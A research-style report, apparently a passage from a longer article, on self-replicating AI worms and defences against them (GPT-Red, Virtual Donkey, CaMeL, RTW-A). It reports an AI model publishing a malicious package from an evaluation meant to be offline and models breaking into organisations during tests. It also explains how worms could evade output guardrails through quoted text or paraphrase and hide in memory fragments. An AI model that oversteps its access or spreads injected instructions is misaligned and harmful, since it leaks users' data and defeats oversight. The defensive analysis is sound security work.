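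This is more like a model-driven code worm than a prompt worm. The attackers used hijacked models for reasoning and separate programs to attack other machines. Symantec believed that each compromise could provide the resources for the next. However, the honeypot never ran the attackers' tools, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had compromised. Neither account describes the agent spreading from one victim's machine to another.

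Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, has made a stronger claim. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* quotes him as saying that "several breakout events" in the previous six months had settled whether AI worms were plausible. He did not name the events in the quoted remark. He may have meant cases like the July break-in at Hugging Face, but Matsuoka points out that it did not involve a self-replicating worm.

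In another incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, a registry for Python software, during an Anthropic evaluation that should have had no internet access. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. Matsuoka uses the case to show how much harm an agent can do through a public registry. But the systems all got the package from the registry, and once infected, they did not publish further copies.

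### How a prompt worm might go unnoticed

The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence against a large and noticeable outbreak, but much weaker evidence against one that was small or hard to notice. If millions of people had received emails listing their correspondents' secrets, some would have complained.

Security companies can scan every new release on npm because the packages are public. A company's mail is private, so the only outsiders who could search it for worms are the firms that supply its email and assistants, and they may not be doing so.

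Small outbreaks are also hard to recognise. With R at 0.5, a worm that starts in one mailbox reaches an average of two, including the first, so each owner might see one strange email and delete it. To identify a worm, an investigator would have to show that an infected assistant, rather than the attacker, wrote that email. This requires the earlier email that infected the assistant and a record of what the assistant read before writing. Matsuoka notes that a one-off injection, a poisoned memory and a model with a hidden backdoor can all leave the same record of tool calls.

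Palo Alto Networks warned during the Moltbook episode that an attacker could plant several harmless-looking fragments in an agent's long-term memory, where they might later combine into a complete instruction. A filter that checks each message separately would not flag them. An agent that is not allowed to run shell commands can carry a worm without doing any damage, as happened in the ClawWorm experiments.

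Companies already miss less subtle attacks. After Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests, Anthropic contacted them and learned that two hadn't noticed. The testmetest worm had been in real repositories since July 2026, but when the company SafeDep investigated it in October, the worm at first seemed limited to accounts the attackers controlled.

### Miessler's forecast

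Security writer Daniel Miessler believes that prompt worms haven't appeared because attackers are waiting for more people to connect agents to their mail. *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, his blog post of 18 August 2026, describes an attacker, perhaps a government, who has spent months or years collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where an AI might read a message. Miessler expected enough people to have connected agents in late 2026 or early 2027, when he also expected freely available models to match GPT-6 or Fable 5.

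The attacker would then use such a model to write injections that no vendor had seen. Each message would export the victim's data and send itself to the victim's contacts. Miessler imagines people waking up to find that terabytes of private data have gone to the attackers or onto the public internet.

He also considers a quieter version, in which the attackers use fewer stolen passwords and publish nothing. A mass leak would make everyone change their passwords within hours, while the quiet attack might go on for months. The quiet version has a larger *D* in the formula.

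Waiting makes sense if an attacker can use their best injections only once. If they released them while *s* was 0.05, the worm would probably die out and vendors would learn how to block it. With *s* at 0.5, the same worm would have ten times the reproduction number. The absence of worms so far therefore needn't be reassuring, since attackers may be waiting for *s* to rise.

But vendors may reduce *c* while the attacker waits. OpenAI claims a sixfold reduction in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection. That benchmark doesn't measure *c*, but if *c* fell by a factor of six while *s* doubled, R would drop to a third of its earlier value. Miessler would probably reply that the attacker's models are improving too, and that the attacker can write new injections shortly before the attack.

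The argument works best for a single patient attacker. A criminal who could make money from a small worm today has little reason to wait and let a government use the opportunity next year, and a researcher or vandal might release one just to see what happens, as Morris did. One impatient attacker would be enough to ruin the plan to wait, so patience alone becomes a weaker explanation for the absence of worms as more people become able to build a working one.

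Miessler describes this as one form the first big AI hack could take, and the period he had in mind had barely begun by December 2026. The lack of an outbreak by then is therefore only weak evidence against him. A year or two without an outbreak, while most people had agents reading and sending their mail, would be much stronger evidence.

### Reasons why R might stay below one

The opposing forecast, that a worm would not spread widely, could hold even if no assistant is perfectly safe, as long as varied products, vendors' filters and central patching keep the average infected host from infecting more than one other.

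Variety among assistants reduces *s*. If three vendors each supply a third of all users and a worm works on only one vendor's product, *s* can't exceed one third. But people at the same company usually have the same assistant, so *s* may be close to 1 for internal mail, where people also trust senders most. Products from different vendors may also run on the same model, and in Zha and Wang's experiment a worm crossed between agent frameworks without changes. Variety therefore seems more likely to contain an outbreak within a few companies than to prevent it.

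Filters and training lower *c* for every customer at once. If R is 5, a vendor's filter would have to stop more than 80% of copies to end the outbreak, even when the attacker had already tested the worm against it.

Central patching shortens *D*, the number of days a host stays infected. With *n* at 10, *c* at 0.2, *s* at 0.5 and *a* at 1, the other factors multiply to 1, so R equals *D*. A provider that removed the worm from each mailbox within a day would stop the outbreak, but it would have to notice quickly. If each host infected one other per day for five days, there would be more than 10,000 infected hosts after two weeks.

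Companies can take months to fix a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting. GitHub, which owns npm, took from 6 June to 2 October 2026 to announce a fix for the flaw Bloom had reported, and it did not say whether the fix covered publishing arrangements already in use. Microsoft took nearly five months to fix EchoLeak. Companies move faster in an emergency, as the rapid removal of the Tensorlake package suggests. A provider could probably block a particular worm's text within hours but take months to fix the weakness that let it in, and the attacker could try a different text in the meantime.

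A company can also stop serving agents that rely on its servers. Edwards wrote in February that Anthropic and OpenAI could have shut down much of the OpenClaw network by cancelling its users' access keys, though this would have angered some of their keenest customers. He expected this option to disappear within a year or two, once hobbyists could run comparable models on their own hardware.

Forecasts about code worms are just as divided. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports that Anthropic's researchers want people to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for a world in which self-copying models "are here to stay". Jonas Guan, who helped build the Toronto worm, considers the Anthropic worm very slow and thinks basic security measures could easily stop it, according to DNA India's Hindi-language explainer *सॉफ्टवेयर बग नहीं,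 खुद सीखकर रूप बदलता है 'AI Worms'*. Neither opinion applies directly to prompt worms, which don't need to move a model.

For ordinary business email, R is probably below one now. Real mailboxes are much larger than those in the Morris II tests, many recipients have no assistant that could pass a worm on, and people still see most drafts before they go out. This is a guess, because it depends on *s* and *a*, which nobody has measured. The risk looks higher where agents post in shared channels without approval, so a first outbreak seems more likely in a company's chat system or a network like Moltbook than in email between strangers.

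### Data that would settle the question

Vendors already have much of the missing data. They can count how many new people their users write to each day, how many of those recipients use an assistant that also writes messages, and how many drafts go out unedited. They should publish the figure for recipients with such assistants separately for mail within a company and mail between companies, because a single average would hide the places where a worm could spread.

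To measure *c*, a vendor could plant a harmless self-copying sentence in test accounts with mailboxes of realistic size and count how often it appeared in outgoing drafts. The test needs a few hundred messages because small differences in *c* around 1% matter so much. If none of 300 independent messages contained the sentence, *c* would be below 1% with about 95% confidence. The vendor would also have to try to improve the sentence between rounds, as a real attacker would, and follow it through several accounts to see whether it survived.

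The share of infected drafts that people miss is harder to measure, because people who know about the experiment will read more carefully. A company could get its employees' general consent in advance, then add a harmless but odd passage to some drafts months later. The passage should sometimes appear in the quoted text below a reply.

Providers could also search for worms directly by looking for a passage that arrives in one account, appears in messages that the account's assistant writes, and then does the same in the recipients' accounts. A provider could estimate R without knowing any of the five factors by counting how many new accounts each infected account infects. Newsletters, signatures and ordinary quoted replies would cause many false alarms, so the search would have to concentrate on passages that read like instructions to an AI.

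If searches of this kind covered the large mail services and found only chains of one or two hops, that would be strong evidence that R was below one for the products then in use. A single chain of ten hops through unrelated companies would show that a prompt worm can spread outside a laboratory, but many such chains would be needed to show that R was above one.

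## Which defences work against which threat

If defenders block one worm's text, the attacker can write another. Defenders disagree about which approach would work for longer, training the model to resist injected instructions, restricting what the application around it can do, or checking outgoing messages for copies of the worm.

### What patching can do

The classic defence against a worm is a patch. Patching the two flaws behind the Morris worm permanently protected a machine from those two attacks.

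Patches also protect AI applications when an attack needs a particular route. Microsoft stopped EchoLeak this way, and the makers of four coding assistants fixed the flaws that AgentHopper used. But Copilot still read strangers' emails after the patch, and the same researchers found three more ways to steal data from it the following year.

A vendor can also retrain the model and give every customer the new version at once. OpenAI did this in December 2025 for the agent in its Atlas browser, after its automated attacker found an email that hijacked the agent. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained the new version against this class of attack.

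Retraining makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but no patch makes it reliably separate instructions from data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This admission is more credible because OpenAI sells agents and has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

### Training against an automated attacker

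OpenAI built GPT-Red, which later found self-replicating injections, mainly to make its own models more robust. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that it learns by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. A round goes as follows:

1. The training system picks a task for a defender, such as answering an email, and a place where an outsider could plausibly add text.
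2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as leaking private data. It tries an attack on the defender, sees what happens and revises the attack.
3. GPT-Red submits its final version. Automatic checks reject it if it changes anything a real outsider couldn't change.
4. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the task.
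5. The training system adjusts both models accordingly.

The defender has to complete its task because it could otherwise win by refusing everything. GPT-Red faces several defenders because it tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks in early experiments with only one. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models, then trained GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red's attacks.

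The table combines results from the paper and from the company's announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

| Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections in scenarios from a public competition | GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, human attackers in 13% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's new indirect injections in the competition scenarios | GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded |
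| Strong attacks and whole types of task left out of training | GPT-5.6 | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| The human attackers' original injections | GPT-5.6 | None succeeded |

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that "stronger" injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol about 3.8% of the time. This is probably the result the paper describes as under 4%.

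The 0.05% figure is the least useful for judging worms. It covers direct injections, which the user types, and measures resistance to the attacker whose attacks OpenAI had used in training. A worm arrives indirectly, so 3.8% is a better guide. That test left out the protections that surround the model in a real product, which would stop some of the attacks. But the 3.8% is also an average over many attacks, and a worm's author would pick the most effective one.

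Part of GPT-Red's advantage over people came from practising on its target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers with only one try, and better when it could test its attacks first. A worm's author could practise in the same way by paying for access to the model. GPT-Red also practised in a simulation before attacking an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

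However, attacks that GPT-Red developed against one model did not always work on others. Wallace and colleagues tested this in an early run against nine models by replaying each successful attack on the other eight. A worm that has to spread between companies using different models would face the same difficulty.

The training also doesn't cover changes to the privileged files that hold an agent's standing instructions. GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a few ordinary files, whereas ClawWorm writes itself into a privileged file. The training therefore prepares a model to resist the message that delivers the worm, but the published results don't show how the model would behave once the worm was among its own instructions.

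### What another laboratory's tests add

Anthropic reported comparable figures in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results of a benchmark of indirect injections. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

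GPT-5.5 scored 20.8% on the same benchmark, so training with GPT-Red seems to have made almost no difference there, although OpenAI's own tests showed a large improvement. Anthropic published the comparison and had an interest in the outcome. Even so, the difference between the benchmark result and OpenAI's results suggests that a model can become much better at resisting one set of attacks without improving much on another. Percentages from different laboratories' tests therefore can't be compared.

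The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Attackers don't choose at random, so the rate may be higher than that.

The success rate for a single attempt understates the risk from repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a very strong attack on that older model worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Some scenarios therefore seem to have withstood nearly every attempt, while others fell quickly.

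Rates this low could still keep a prompt worm from spreading widely. If the worm had a 3.8% chance of infecting each assistant that read it, each infected assistant would have to reach at least 27 others for the outbreak to keep growing. But model training does very little against a code worm that carries its own open-weight model.

### Checking outgoing text for copies

A self-replicating prompt has to appear both in what a model reads and in what it writes. Cohen and colleagues based the Virtual Donkey, their guardrail against Morris II, on this fact. It compares the assistant's draft with each email the model read, using three measures of overlap:

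- the short sequences of words they share;
- the words they share when small changes are allowed;
- the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both.

The guardrail takes the highest score on each measure and passes the three scores to a simple classifier. If the classifier raises an alarm, the user sees a warning and decides whether to send the message. The check doesn't need another call to a language model, so it adds little delay or cost.

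Cohen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 10,000 messages that a model wrote for 100 Enron employees. Half of the messages contained the worm. The detector caught every worm in the test set (a true-positive rate of 1.0) and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless messages.

Half of the test messages contained a worm, but in ordinary mail almost none would. Suppose that a company's assistants write 10,000 messages and one contains a worm. The guardrail catches it and also flags

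0.015 × 9,999 ≈ 150

harmless messages. Only one alarm in 151 is real, or about 0.7%. If an outbreak grew until one message in a hundred carried the worm, there would be 100 true alarms and about 149 false ones, so 40% would be real. An alarm is therefore least believable at the start of an outbreak, when acting on it would do the most good.

Someone who sends 30 messages a day would see a false alarm about every two days and might learn to ignore the alarms. A security team could do better by comparing alarms from many accounts, because a worm would keep producing the same passage, while harmless overlaps would mostly differ between messages.

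Cohen and colleagues also tested the guardrail on worms and emails unlike those in its training data. The table shows its results at the normal setting and its false alarms when they adjusted it to catch every worm.

| What was new | Worms caught | False alarms | False alarms when it catches every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| A payload that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
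| A payload that advertises a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| A payload that imitates a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| The emails, which were Hillary Clinton's | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At its normal setting, the guardrail worked well against new jailbreaks and payloads, but it flagged one in eight harmless messages in Clinton's emails. Setting it to catch every worm usually made it useless, because it then flagged about half or more of all harmless messages.

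A defender doesn't need perfect detection to end an outbreak, although Cohen and colleagues consider it essential. Catching 93.6% of copies would cut a reproduction number of 5 to 0.32, provided that users deleted every message the guardrail caught.

Paraphrased copies would be a bigger problem. The worms in these tests contained instructions to repeat their text word for word, so the overlap was large. Rewording would reduce it, and thorough rewording would probably defeat all three measures. A reworded copy may still work, since ClawWorm's chat version averaged three hops even though models reworded it along the way. Zha and Wang found that worms designed to survive summarising and paraphrasing kept more of their effect, though they published no figures. A check that compared meanings might catch more of these copies, but it would also raise more false alarms, because a good reply often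 restates the email it answers.

Cohen and colleagues did not test the guardrail against attackers who try to evade it, and they accept that such attackers might succeed. The guardrail checks only the model's output, so if the mail program automatically quotes the original message below the reply, the worm could spread in the quoted text undetected. An alarm also does not remove the worm from the user's mailbox, so the assistant may retrieve it again.

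Filters on incoming text are meant to stop the first infection instead. OpenAI considers them a poor defence against well-developed attacks, because recognising such an attack is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. Cohen and colleagues discuss storing only mail from known senders. That could keep out the attacker's first email, but later copies of the worm come from colleagues and customers, whose mail the filter would let through. It would also make the assistant less helpful with new customers.

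### Separating instructions from data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL tries to keep hostile text away from an agent's decisions, whether or not the model can recognise the text as hostile. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and tests how well it works when several agents cooperate.

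Suppose Dana asks her assistant to find the new delivery date in the supplier's email and send it to a customer. A planning model receives her request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has a reading model extract the date, and sends the date to the customer. The reading model receives the email but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It can also enforce rules, for example by blocking private data from going to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

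If the email contains an instruction to forward Dana's price list, the model that reads the email may try to follow it. The price list still isn't forwarded, because the program has no step that forwards anything, whatever the model outputs.

CaMeL seems stronger against worms that make an agent send extra messages than against those that, like Morris II, travel in messages the user requested. Dana was going to write to the customer anyway, so the worm doesn't need to add a step to the program. It only needs the reading model to include its text in the message. The developer could prevent this here by accepting only a date from the reading model, but that wouldn't work when Dana wants a full reply based on several old emails. A rule against sending private data would stop the theft but not the worm's spread, because the worm's own text isn't private.

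The separation can also fail when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database, another sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL. A user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as data, then put it into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and emailed the data to the outsider.

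Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter prevents data from entering the instruction channel. They tested it with five models, using 949 attacks on each, and measured how much the defence reduced the agents' usefulness on a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
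| Attacks that succeeded, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Drop in tasks completed, average of five models | None | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Drop in tasks completed, average of the two strongest models | None | 13.4 points | About 14 points |

Much of the loss comes from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the steps its program already contains. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

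The averages hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded, but none of those on GPT-5.5 did. With GPT-5.5, CaMeL makes the agent less useful for no measured gain in security. The best reason to use it anyway is that the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might get through. CaMeL would protect even against an attack nobody had thought of, as long as its interpreter worked correctly. The current interpreter can miss some indirect ways in which untrusted data affects a value, so it doesn't yet fully provide this protection.

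Multi-CaMeL also assumes that agents form a tree in which each one takes instructions from a single parent. Agents that post in a shared channel, where a prompt worm seems most likely to spread, don't fit this pattern. Other successors address different weaknesses. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about the order of actions over time, because CaMeL's own policies mostly deal with one moment. *CapLite* (2026) is meant for agents that run on small models and doesn't rely on the model to write its own security rules.

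### Permissions and human approval

Limiting permissions works best when the owner knows which harm to prevent. Blocking ClawWorm's shell commands, for example, stopped the harm but not the spread. In Zha and Wang's tests, the only limits that stopped both spread and survival also left the agent unable to do its normal work.

Permissions that change with the task may limit an assistant's usefulness less than fixed ones. *CapLite* describes an earlier system called Progent, which writes a policy from the user's request, checks it before each tool call and updates it after each successful one. If Dana asked her assistant only to summarise her mail, such a system could block it from sending any. But if she asked it to answer her mail, it would need permission to send, and a worm could then use that permission.

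Users can also limit an agent's access. OpenAI recommends letting Atlas browse logged out where possible and giving it specific tasks, because an instruction to take "whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence it.

Human approval lets the agent keep the permission but requires a person to confirm actions that affect the outside world. Atlas is designed to ask for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. A ChatGPT feature called Safe Url looks for cases where the assistant would send information from the conversation to a third party, then either shows the user what would be sent or blocks it. This covers data hidden in a web address, which a rule about emails would miss.

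OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks these confirmations stop, but the time they take is easier to estimate. If reading a draft takes ten seconds, reading 10,000 drafts takes almost 28 hours. Spending a minute on each of the 151 messages that the Virtual Donkey flagged in the example above would take about two and a half hours. A guardrail with many false alarms can therefore still be useful if people use it to choose which messages to check.

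Requiring approval also makes an agent less useful. An agent that works overnight can't send anything until its owner wakes up, and an owner who switches approval off to avoid the delay loses the protection.

### Stopping stored text from taking control later

Many of the worms that spread among agents put their text in a file or memory and wait for the agent to read it again. In May 2026, Zha and Wang proposed a defence called RTW-A that interrupts this sequence. It labels text from outsiders as tainted, along with anything an agent writes after reading such text, and keeps the labels between sessions. It then applies four rules:

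- The agent can't change the files that define its identity and policies while it is running.
- It can't load a tainted file into the model's context while it is able to take high-risk actions, such as sending messages or running programs.
- New memories go into a separate store, and only short entries of approved types move into the memory that the agent loads automatically.
- After reading any untrusted content, the agent loses its high-risk permissions, or needs approval to use them, until its context is reset or a check outside the model clears the content.

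A program can still check a tainted file and report, for example, whether its format is valid, because the model never sees the text. The agent can also keep summarising and sorting emails after it loses its high-risk permissions.

Zha and Wang prove that, if the system enforces the rules perfectly, no worm can write itself into storage, return to the model and then cause a high-risk action. They assume that every relevant read and action passes through the system's controls, that no label is lost, and that the system refuses high-risk actions after the model has read untrusted content. If a person may approve those actions instead, the guarantee depends on that person's judgement.

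In tests on one of the researchers' three agent frameworks, RTW-A blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and they report that ordinary work continued. They don't give the number of trials, the share of normal tasks the agents completed or the delay. The result is encouraging but gives little indication of how much RTW-A would interfere with normal work, which could be considerable for an email assistant. Almost everything Dana's assistant reads comes from outsiders, so it would need her approval for nearly every reply. For her, RTW-A would work much like a confirmation button, with better protection for the assistant's files and memory.

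### Matching defences to threats

None of the defences built for assistants would stop a code worm from breaking into a machine through a weak password. Networks at risk need the older measures that the Toronto test network lacked, such as active firewalls, monitoring and limits on which machines can connect to each other.

In the table, "spread only" marks a defence that can keep a worm from reaching further hosts but doesn't prevent the first infection.

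| Defence | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Prompt worm | Model-driven code worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patches | No | Close one route | Close one route | Close one route | Close one route |
| Model training | Helps | Helps | Helps against stored instructions, but not training poisoning | Helps against infection and spread | Very little if the attacker controls the model |
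| Storing mail only from known senders | No | Helps with stored mail | Helps with stored mail | May stop the first infection, but not copies from known contacts | No |
| Checking output for copies | No | No | No | Spread only, and weak against paraphrase | No |
| Separating instructions from data | No | Strong against hijacked actions | Strong against actions triggered by stored text | Spread only, and incomplete if the worm travels in a requested message | No |
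| Permission limits | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Spread only, if the agent can't send or post | Spread only, if stolen accounts open few other machines |
| Human approval | Little, since the user often writes the jailbreak | Helps if the harm is visible | Helps if the harm is visible | Spread only, if the person notices the copy | No |
| Temporal re-entry defence | No | Limits the harm | Keeps stored text from controlling a powerful agent | Spread only | No |
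| Dividing networks and removing infections quickly | No | No | No | Spread only, if someone also deletes the stored text | Spread only |
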